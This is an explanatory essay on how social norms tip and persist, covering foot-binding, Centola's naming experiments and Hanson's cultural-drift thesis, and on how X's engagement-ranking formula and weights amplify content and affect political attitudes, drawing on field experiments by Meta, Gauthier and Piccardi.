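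When people hide their doubts about a norm, others overestimate how many agree with it, and the norm can persist after losing its support. Suppose nine of the ten people in an office dislike answering messages at night, but each thinks the others approve, and each would stop only after seeing two colleagues stop. Nobody goes first, so the norm continues even though 90% oppose it. If any two of the nine stopped openly, the other seven would stop too. An outsider would have trouble predicting this because, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, it is hard to know at any given time whether norms reflect what people actually think.

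*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many open dissenters it takes to overturn a convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In every round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

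In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31%, and between 72 and 100% of the other players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

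The researchers' model explains why the change is so sudden. Players choose whichever name has served them best in about their last twelve encounters. In a large group where 15% use the new name, only about one player in 1,500 will by chance have met it in more than half of those encounters. At 25%, about one in 70 will have. Those players switch, which makes the new name more common and leads more players to switch.

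Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their players had no reason to care which name won, whereas people may be deeply attached to a real norm. When the researchers built a preference for the old convention into their model, the minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly, but this result comes from a simulation. A minority that can rid an office of an unpopular rule could also overturn one that everybody values. The researchers mention work on the Chinese government's efforts to steer social media discussion through people posing as ordinary users.

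### Foot-binding

Foot-binding survived all of these checks. For roughly a thousand years, Chinese families bound young girls' feet tightly enough to deform them, often breaking the toes. The practice caused lifelong pain and disability, but women with bound feet still had children and raised daughters, so it did not wipe out the families that followed it. It was so widespread among the Han Chinese majority that many families had no neighbours of similar standing who didn't practise it. Most mothers were unwilling to spare their daughters because a girl with unbound feet might not find a husband. The Manchu rulers of the seventeenth century, whose own women did not bind their feet, tried to ban the practice and gave up.

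After a thousand years, foot-binding vanished in many places within about a generation, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explains both its long survival and its sudden end by treating it as a convention of the marriage market. A family that stopped alone put its daughters' marriage prospects at risk, but many families could safely stop together. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Other scholars give more weight to factory-made cloth, which reduced the value of the handwork that girls with bound feet did at home. On either account, the harm alone was not enough to end the practice.

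### Has modern culture already lost its way?

The economist Robin Hanson believes that the old checks worked fairly well and that the modern world has dismantled them. His *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can correct its course faster than the road bends. Variety and selection correct a culture's course, while a changing environment and the culture's own drift push it off course.

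Hanson says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that famine, war and disease removed those that developed harmful norms. Conditions changed slowly, and the population doubled about once every thousand years. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single elite culture now shapes norms across much of the world. Cultures rarely die out, the economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival.

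Hanson worries about norms that people can change only together, not about technology and business methods, which individuals and firms can vary by themselves. Falling birth rates are his main example of how such norms become maladaptive, by which he means that they make a lineage shrink. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish to come to dominate the world, since their populations double about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion in 260 years, if almost nobody left it and nothing slowed its growth.

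Some evidence supports his claim about speed. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* estimates that 11 cultural traits changed about three times per 10,000 years on average, close to the median rate for three other language families. The most stable traits (shamanism, warfare and beliefs about paternity) changed only about once in that time. These are broad categories, however, so we can learn little from the estimates about how quickly more specific rules of conduct changed.

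Hanson writes that neighbours "quickly replaced" a culture that had gone astray, but the New Guinea figures imply that even among warring clans a very useful norm would have needed centuries to spread. Selection between groups may have been fast enough when the world changed slowly, but it is far too slow for a world whose economy doubles every twenty years. Hanson could therefore be right about the present even if he overestimates how fast selection worked in the past.

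The main objection to Hanson's thesis is that much of what he calls drift is moral progress. The changes he lists as possible results of relaxed selection include more democracy and leisure, and less war and domination. Many people sought those changes and would defend them after long reflection. New circumstances can also make an old norm pointless, as reliable contraception did for some rules about chastity. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants should want an adaptive culture. This reply has some force, but values also spread to people who are not descended from those who first held them.

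The dispute arises partly because a "bad" norm can mean one that is maladaptive or one that is unwanted. Small families may be maladaptive in Hanson's sense but not unwanted, if the people who have them would choose them again after careful thought. People who practised foot-binding kept having descendants for a thousand years, yet many of those who lived with it came to reject it. A fall in fertility is therefore not, by itself, evidence that norms have drifted in an unwanted direction.

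### What resistance requires

If hunger and conquest are poor guardians, people have to do much of the work themselves. To resist a change in its norms, a society needs to be able to do five things:

- Notice the change and identify its cause. Slow or universal harm leaves people with nothing to compare, unless they have records of how they used to live or contact with people who live differently. The Xhosa could see that each promised date had failed, but many blamed the refusers instead of the prophecy.
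- Voice dissent. Objectors need to be able to speak without losing their family, friends or livelihood, because their silence misleads everyone else about how much support the norm has.
- Coordinate. Objectors have to find one another and act at about the same time. Scattered refusals would have ruined the marriage prospects of individual Chinese girls, while joint pledges protected them.
- Enforce the norms they want to keep. Somebody has to bear the cost of objecting when a colleague breaks a good rule. Since punishment works equally well for bad rules, this ability is only as useful as the group's judgement about what to punish.
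- Keep alternatives alive. A society can return to another way of living more easily if some of its members still practise it. During the cattle-killing, a refuser named Nkonki begged cattle from his elder brother, a believer, to save them from slaughter.

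## How ranking algorithms choose what spreads

A society has to notice a change in its norms before it can resist it, and people now see much of what others say and do through ranked feeds. Most major platforms order these feeds by predicted engagement. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to examine because it has published its ranking code and the numbers in its formula.

### From candidate posts to a feed

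When someone opens the "For You" feed, X's software first gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the notes to its code (X, 2026). One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, called Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix represents the user's history as one list of numbers and each post as another, and keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts. The software gathers a few thousand candidates for each feed, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code.

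A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of many possible actions on each post, based on what she has recently liked, replied to and shared. In May 2026 X listed 15 such actions, from liking a post to reporting it. By August the model was making about 60 predictions, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

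The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted chance that this user will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight X gives to that action. The table applies four of the August 2026 weights to two imaginary posts, a bicycle repair tip and a jibe at a political party. The percentages are invented.

| Action | Weight | Tip: chance | Tip: points | Jibe: chance | Jibe: points |
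|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Score | | | 0.093 | | 0.147 |

The user is less than half as likely to like the jibe as the tip, but the jibe ranks higher because she is six times as likely to reply to it. If her chance of tapping "not interested" on the jibe rose to 0.25%, the tip would rank first.

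The August code also gives a repost a weight of 1, a quotation 5, and a report to the moderators −234, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the release. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take that action, not the number of times people have taken it. X's developers explained this a day after many readers divided 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so they need a large weight to matter. For a viewer with a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

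The software then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It cuts the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% and of the third to about 44%, with a floor of 25%. It can also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and it spaces out posts that are too alike. It then selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares if safety filters remove any.

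Finally, X records what the user does. This record helps shape her next feed, and engineers train later models on records like it. Each new model therefore learns mostly from reactions to posts that an earlier model selected, and learns little about posts that hardly anyone saw.

### What the latest ranker does differently

In 2019 Twitter's ranking model used thousands of features that described the tweet, its author and the reader, such as the tweet's age and whether it had a picture. X now says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that a transformer learns what is relevant from people's past behaviour. This makes the system harder to inspect. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any political bias is now in the trained model rather than in code that outsiders can read.

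The weights have also changed over time. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the 2023 weights for a like (0.5) and a repost (1) were the same as in August 2026, but the weight for a reply was different, at 13.5. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release, the weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and December 2026 and reached −55.72, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. A company can alter what its ranker favours in an afternoon, whereas people's taste for gossip or bad news probably changes slowly, if at all.

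Perhaps the most important change is that the formula now rewards viewing time, which people hardly control. The 2023 version seemed to ignore how long people paused on a tweet. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, arguing that rewarding pauses would spread trashy content that people stare at but would never pass on. The August 2026 code gives 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. If those seconds enter the sum unscaled, 25 of them add more points than the bicycle tip's entire score. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was building models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

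Even with these numbers, nobody can calculate how far a post will spread. Narayanan gives the example of paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by two to four in 2023. Their reach could have grown by a smaller or larger factor, because each time a post is shown, it draws new reactions that affect whether it is shown again. Researchers have to compare feeds to find out what a ranker promotes.

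### How small advantages compound

Suppose that 10% of the posts on some topic are harsh, and that in every round a harsh post inspires 10% more new posts like itself than a calm one does. The odds of a post being harsh start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each round:

odds after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.1ⁿ

Harsh posts make up 22% of posts after ten rounds, more than half after 24, and more than 90% after 47. With an advantage of only 1%, they would need 221 rounds to reach half.

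How long this takes depends on the length of a round. The useful norm in the New Guinea example had twice this advantage, but each round was a human generation, so it took about 600 years to spread widely. If each round lasts a day, harsh posts go from one in ten to a majority in less than a month.

The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, which is unlikely because readers tire of a style, companies change their ranking weights, and people soften what they repeat. X's feed also mostly drops posts after about two days, so the advantage of a single post can't compound for long. The advantage of a style or an opinion can, but only if people keep writing new posts that resemble the successful ones.

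### What engagement ranking amplifies

Whether a ranking algorithm amplifies something depends on the baseline for comparison. An audit by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed and with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the top tweets from the ranked feeds of about 800 users, along with the newest tweets from the accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about tweets from both sets.

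Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Users reported that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones.

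These gaps are large compared with the 10% advantage in the example above, since the odds that a political tweet was angry were about 50% higher in the ranked feed. But the audit measured a single round of selection from tweets people had already written, so it cannot show whether anger grew from month to month.

Results from Facebook and Instagram are more mixed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, and published the results as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*. On Facebook, those users saw less uncivil content, which fits the Twitter audit. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's ranking had apparently been showing users less of both, so engagement ranking can select for different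 content depending on what else a company includes in the formula.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study of X, in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. They then used the same scale to score the posts in each user's For You feed and Following feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and that the ranker counts an angry response as interest in seeing more.

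Part of the gap may arise because people mostly follow accounts they find congenial, so a feed that adds strangers would probably fit their values less well, however it ranked them. The effect also differed between groups. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) notes that users who called themselves Democrats got more posts designed to enrage, for reasons that remain unclear.

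X may also have changed since the researchers collected their data. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that X had since given them a "15x boost" on friends' posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Bier as claiming a very large reduction in ragebait, though its writer had not noticed one. In the published code, the boost adds 15 points to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other, raising it from 5 to 20, which multiplies it by four rather than 15. The change would boost arguments between friends as much as friendly conversations, but it makes strangers' provocations less competitive.

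### Do users get what they choose?

Defenders of ranking can answer that the software only reflects what people do. Nobody made the user reply to the jibe, and she could have replied to the bicycle tips if she preferred them. This is partly true. Negative feedback carries a lot of weight, and Narayanan points out that people can improve their feeds by taking some time to tell the system what they don't want.

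But users do not choose the weights. If X lowered the weight on replies from 5 to 1, the tip in the table would score 0.073 and the jibe 0.027. The order would reverse even though the user's predicted behaviour had stayed the same. Every ranking of this kind depends on both what people do and a company's decision about which actions count and how much.

People also say they want something different from what they respond to. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to favour, and software re-ranked the posts to match. The new order did not correlate with the engagement-based order. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed would put first. They also considered the feed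 as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and asking whether it held a balance of views, which are preferences that a click on one post cannot express.

It is less clear which values engagement ranking favours. The 2025 study found that engagement feeds prioritise individualistic values, while Epstein's team, writing for the technology site Stuff, reported that X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe. These findings can both be true, because the first measures how much of each value a feed contains and the second measures how much the ranker adds. Neither justifies the general claim that engagement ranking pushes a culture towards or away from individualism.

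Stated preferences have faults too. People may ask for serious journalism because it sounds respectable and then be bored by it. In the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it might also have shown them fewer tweets from the other political side. A person's considered preferences could differ from both her clicks and her quick survey answers. Still, the gap between clicks and survey answers means that clicks don't prove users approve of what they see.

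### What ranking does well

A chronological feed also favors some posts over others. Someone who follows 300 accounts that average ten posts a day has 3,000 new posts to read. If she reads 100 of them, which ones she sees depends on when she opens the app, and the people who post most often get most of her attention. X's ranking algorithm limits that advantage by lowering the scores of repeated posts from the same author.

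Ranking is most valuable when the useful post comes from a stranger. A person with a rare illness may never have heard of the one patient who has described how to manage a side effect of the treatment. A chronological feed of people she follows would not show her that patient's post, but a search that matches her history against everyone's posts might. The lift for little-known authors gives such a post a chance even if it has few readers, and compounding would then help it spread, just as it helps harsh posts.

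Twitter's engineers reported on the blog of the machine-learning software TensorFlow (2019) that users were more satisfied with a ranked timeline, according to both their metrics and their surveys. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the Twitter audit supports it, because it found that users slightly preferred ranked tweets overall. The benefit seems to lie mainly outside politics.

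A ranking algorithm can identify useful material only from how people respond to it. Patients might read a post about a side effect slowly and to the end without liking it or replying. Counting the time people spend on each item would promote that post, but it would also promote a video of a car crash unless the model can distinguish careful reading from gawking.

### How writers adapt

Ranking algorithms influence what people post as well as what they see, because people see which posts do well and adjust. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) measured this in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users whose outraged tweets had earned more likes and shares than usual expressed more outrage afterwards. Doubling the usual feedback predicted only about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day, though small daily changes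 can add up.

Because popular users might have been getting angrier for other reasons, such as the news, the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants chose between outraged and neutral posts, received likes, and learned to pick whichever kind earned more. On real platforms, likes come from other people, but the ranking algorithm determines how many people see a post and can like it. The study also found that users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, perhaps because outrage had already become a habit.

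Some writers can learn what the algorithm rewards from published advice instead of trial and error. After the August release, the trade site Social Media Today relayed a journalist's interpretation of the weights as advice on what to post. Mick ends his account with long lists of what the algorithm "likes" and doesn't. Once people write for the formula, a reply no longer indicates quite the same thing as it did when X's engineers chose its weight.

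According to Mick, X has begun to respond by labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. He cites notes in X's code that describe giving a labelled post no credit for predicted replies, but he could not confirm that this rule was active. If it works, writers will gain nothing in the ranking by openly asking for replies. Posts that provoke people without asking them for anything would be much harder to detect.

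### Misjudging what others think

People learn norms partly by watching what others do, but the sample they see in a feed is unrepresentative, partly because the people who write most are unlike the rest. The Pew Research Center found in *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) that 10% of American adult users had written 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics.

Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 members write five harsh posts a day each, while the other 900 write one calm post a day. Harsh posts make up 500 of the 1,400 daily posts, or 36%. If a ranking algorithm makes each harsh post twice as likely to appear as a calm one, 53% of what people see is harsh. A member scrolling through her feed would reasonably conclude that most people there talk this way, when only one in ten does. In the model of conformist copying, common variants spread and rare ones decline. A norm held by 10%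 of members should therefore shrink, but if learners judge by the feed, they take it for the majority norm and it grows.

Readers also tend to overestimate how angry each writer is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they posted about politics and asked how outraged they felt. Other people then read the tweets and judged the writers to be more outraged than the writers had reported. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, feeds of tweets whose outrage readers had overestimated led participants to see the whole group as angrier, more extreme and more accepting of hostile language.

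Such mistakes can matter even if a feed changes nobody's own opinions. Someone who dislikes hostile talk but believes that most people accept it has a reason to keep quiet, and if she stops posting, everyone else sees fewer calm posts. A feed can also change people's own opinions, according to an experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

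## Do ranked feeds change what people believe?

People who use X every day differ from people who never open it in age, education and interest in politics, so comparing their opinions can't show what the feed did. Field experiments avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Three such experiments since 2020 seem to contradict one another. One found no effect on political attitudes, another found an effect only when people switched to a ranked feed, and the third changed how people felt about the other party within ten days.

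### Meta, 2020: ranking switched off

In the experiment by Guess and colleagues around the 2020 US election, academics and staff of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some volunteers a chronological feed for three months. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, the chronological feed on Facebook contained 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. Volunteers with ranked feeds spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

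Surveys found no significant difference between the groups in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Two sister experiments had similar results. In one, removing reshared posts made people less informed about the news but no less polarized. The second, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for some of its 23,377 users and found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including respect for election norms.

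"No significant change" is a weaker claim than "no change". Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ, with a 95% confidence interval for each estimate. If they repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect, but also with every other value inside it. Tom Cunningham, on the blog tecunningham (2023), points out that the three experiments' estimates for affective polarization were all smaller than 0.03 SD, with intervals reaching about 0.03 SD to either side. These results rule out a large, quick effect but not a small one.

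The experiments support only the narrower claim that taking one feature away for three months does not depolarize people who have used the platform for years. Clegg (2023), writing as Meta's president of global affairs, drew a broader conclusion in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, saying there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Neil Malhotra, a lead author of two of the studies, told Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, that social media might still have created polarization in the past.

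During the experiment, Meta also made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in this period. Some of the 69% gap between the two feeds may therefore come from these emergency measures rather than ordinary ranking. Nobody outside Meta can say how much, because the company has not published the dates and effects of most of the changes. This weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the finding about attitudes, though the comparison group did have a milder feed than usual.

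Outsiders have also questioned the studies' independence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's own evaluator, Michael Wagner, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The studies' age may now matter more, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, as UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes.

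### X, 2023: ranking switched on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test the effects of moving people both onto and off a ranked feed, because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Working without the company's cooperation, they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, 76% of whom had been using the ranked feed. They randomly assigned each person a feed and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

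Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had started on the chronological feed. Comparing those who stayed on it with those who moved to the ranked feed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The other 3,760 or so had started on the ranked feed, and a similar comparison among them gives the effect of switching it off.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues still compared people by the feed they were randomly assigned, whichever one they used, which gives an intention-to-treat effect. Excluding those who switched would have biased the comparison, since people who abandon a ranked feed may be the ones who dislike its politics. Including them somewhat dilutes the estimate. If a feed moved every reader by ten points and a tenth of the people assigned to it never looked at it, the intention-to-treat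 effect would be nine points.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7). About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a gap of 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Several of these intervals only narrowly exclude zero, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

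Switching the algorithm off changed the index by about 0.02 SD, well within the range of chance. This comparison included three times as many people as the other, so a reversal of 0.12 SD would very likely have shown up. Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts from political activists, but 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who had switched to the ranked feed started following some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists. By the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative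 account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

People who turn ranking off still see posts from many of the accounts it led them to follow. The researchers worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain after the seven weeks, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the feeds of those who had switched to the ranked feed. Long-time users of the ranked feed had little to gain from leaving it, because they would still be following the accounts they had found through it.

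The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to be in control. The evidence on following is also limited, since it comes from the 556 people in the switching-on comparison who shared their account names. The shift in opinion seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

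### X, 2024: hostile posts moved up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's ranking on and changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts. *Science* published a later version in 2025. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign, all with at least some politics in their feeds. A browser extension intercepted each batch of posts and sent the political ones to a language model, which checked them for eight signs of hostility, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, approval of partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

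The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, so that they saw 91% fewer of them. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from participants' own side of politics, so that they saw 23% more. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed in X's order.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects in two separate groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three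 years of the national trend in affective polarization.

Participants in the study saw about 17 hostile posts a day on average. The first treatment removed about 15 of these and the second added about four, yet the two had effects of similar size. Adding a hostile post might therefore have a larger effect than removing one, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Nyhan and colleagues similarly suggest that seeing more posts from like-minded sources might polarize people more than seeing fewer depolarizes them.

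It is not clear how long the effects last. People whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not ask about feelings toward the other party again after that survey, so the extra warmth may also have faded within days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports on five other changes to feeds, tested with 9,386 people recruited in 2024.

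### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Feelings about the other party | Views on policy and current issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues (Meta) | Ranking off | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues (X) | Ranking on | No clear change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues (X) | Ranking off | No clear change | No clear change |
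| Piccardi and colleagues (X) | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not reported |
| Piccardi and colleagues (X) | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder | Not reported |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Switching ranking off had no clear effect on users of either company's platform, and switching it on or off did not change their feelings about the other party. Two results need explaining: opinions shifted when people switched ranking on, and Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party when the other teams could not.

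The amount of hostile content removed probably explains much of the second. A chronological feed changes several things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but brought in more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have worked against each other. Uncivil posts also made up only about 3% of the average participant's Facebook feed, so cutting them by 43% removed between one and two posts in every hundred. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten in every hundred. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined hostile content differently, but a sevenfold difference is large.

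Opinions may have shifted partly because people had not yet made up their minds about the topics. Most American adults have had years to decide how they feel about Democrats and Republicans, and Malhotra calls such attitudes "very sticky". The investigations into Trump were still news in the summer of 2023. People may form their view of a new event partly from how the accounts in their feed talk about it, and a ranking algorithm has more influence at that stage than later.

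Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that Meta's volunteers resembled the long-time users of X's ranked feed, who had already followed accounts that the ranking had shown them. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has switched ranking on for Facebook users who had never had it. Nyhan and colleagues found that their treatment's effects did not depend on how long people had been on Facebook, but even the newest members had already used a ranked feed.

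As further support, Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. Leaving reportedly reduced political polarization, but Cunningham shows that this result is fragile. About half of the effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook affects what news people see. Neither of the experiment's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly.

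### How much is a tenth of a standard deviation?

Suppose an attitude follows a bell curve and a feed moves everyone 0.1 SD in the same direction. The average person then holds the view that someone at the 54th percentile held before. Support for an evenly split proposal rises from 50% to 54%, support for a less popular one from 10% to about 12%, and support for an extreme position from 1% to 1.3%. The shift would be hard to notice in conversation with a friend, but four points can decide an evenly split referendum. The rarest views grow most in proportion, with support for the extreme position rising by nearly a third.

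A real shift would vary from person to person. In the experiment on X, Democrats barely moved, so the people who did move must have moved by more than the average. A change in priorities also doesn't translate directly into votes. Party identification did not change in the same experiment.

Such effects cannot keep adding up at the same rate. A shift of 0.12 SD every seven weeks would come to about 0.9 SD in a year, whereas affective polarization in the United States took four decades to grow by 1.1 SD. Opinions on current events can change faster than feelings about parties, but they can't keep moving in one direction at that speed. The effect that Gauthier and colleagues measured probably arises mostly in the first weeks or months, as people find new accounts to follow, and then levels off.

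A small effect in an experiment can still be part of a large effect on society. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's total effect on polarization is 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would detect, because the experiments changed only some of what each participant saw, on one platform, for an average of about six weeks before the survey. If the true effect in the experiments were 0.03 SD, the total effect would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or between a quarter and a little over half of the increase in American polarization. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the increase, because polarization had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan hostility.

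Averages may be especially misleading for norms. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, a new convention failed to spread in one group and took over in another that had one more dissenter. If 22% of a community were willing to break a norm openly, a shift of 0.1 SD would raise that share to about 25%. This would make no visible difference in most communities, but it might overturn the norm in one close to its tipping point. The three feed experiments did not test this, because none altered the feeds of a whole community.

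### What happens to both groups at once

An experiment that switches some users to a chronological feed measures the difference between two groups, so it cannot detect a change that affects both equally. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 people, ranking has made everyone ten points more hostile. Nine of those points come from members writing more harshly, and one comes from each person's own feed putting the harshest posts on top. A member who switches to a chronological feed becomes only one point less hostile, because she still reads the same writers, so an experiment on a few dozen members would find an effect of one point.

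Ranking must have affected even the chronological feeds in the Meta experiments to some degree. According to Iyer, the researchers noted that people with chronological feeds saw posts from friends who still had ranked ones. Those friends decided what to share after seeing what the algorithm showed them. News outlets and politicians had also spent years learning which posts do well, and people in both feed groups read the posts shaped by that experience.

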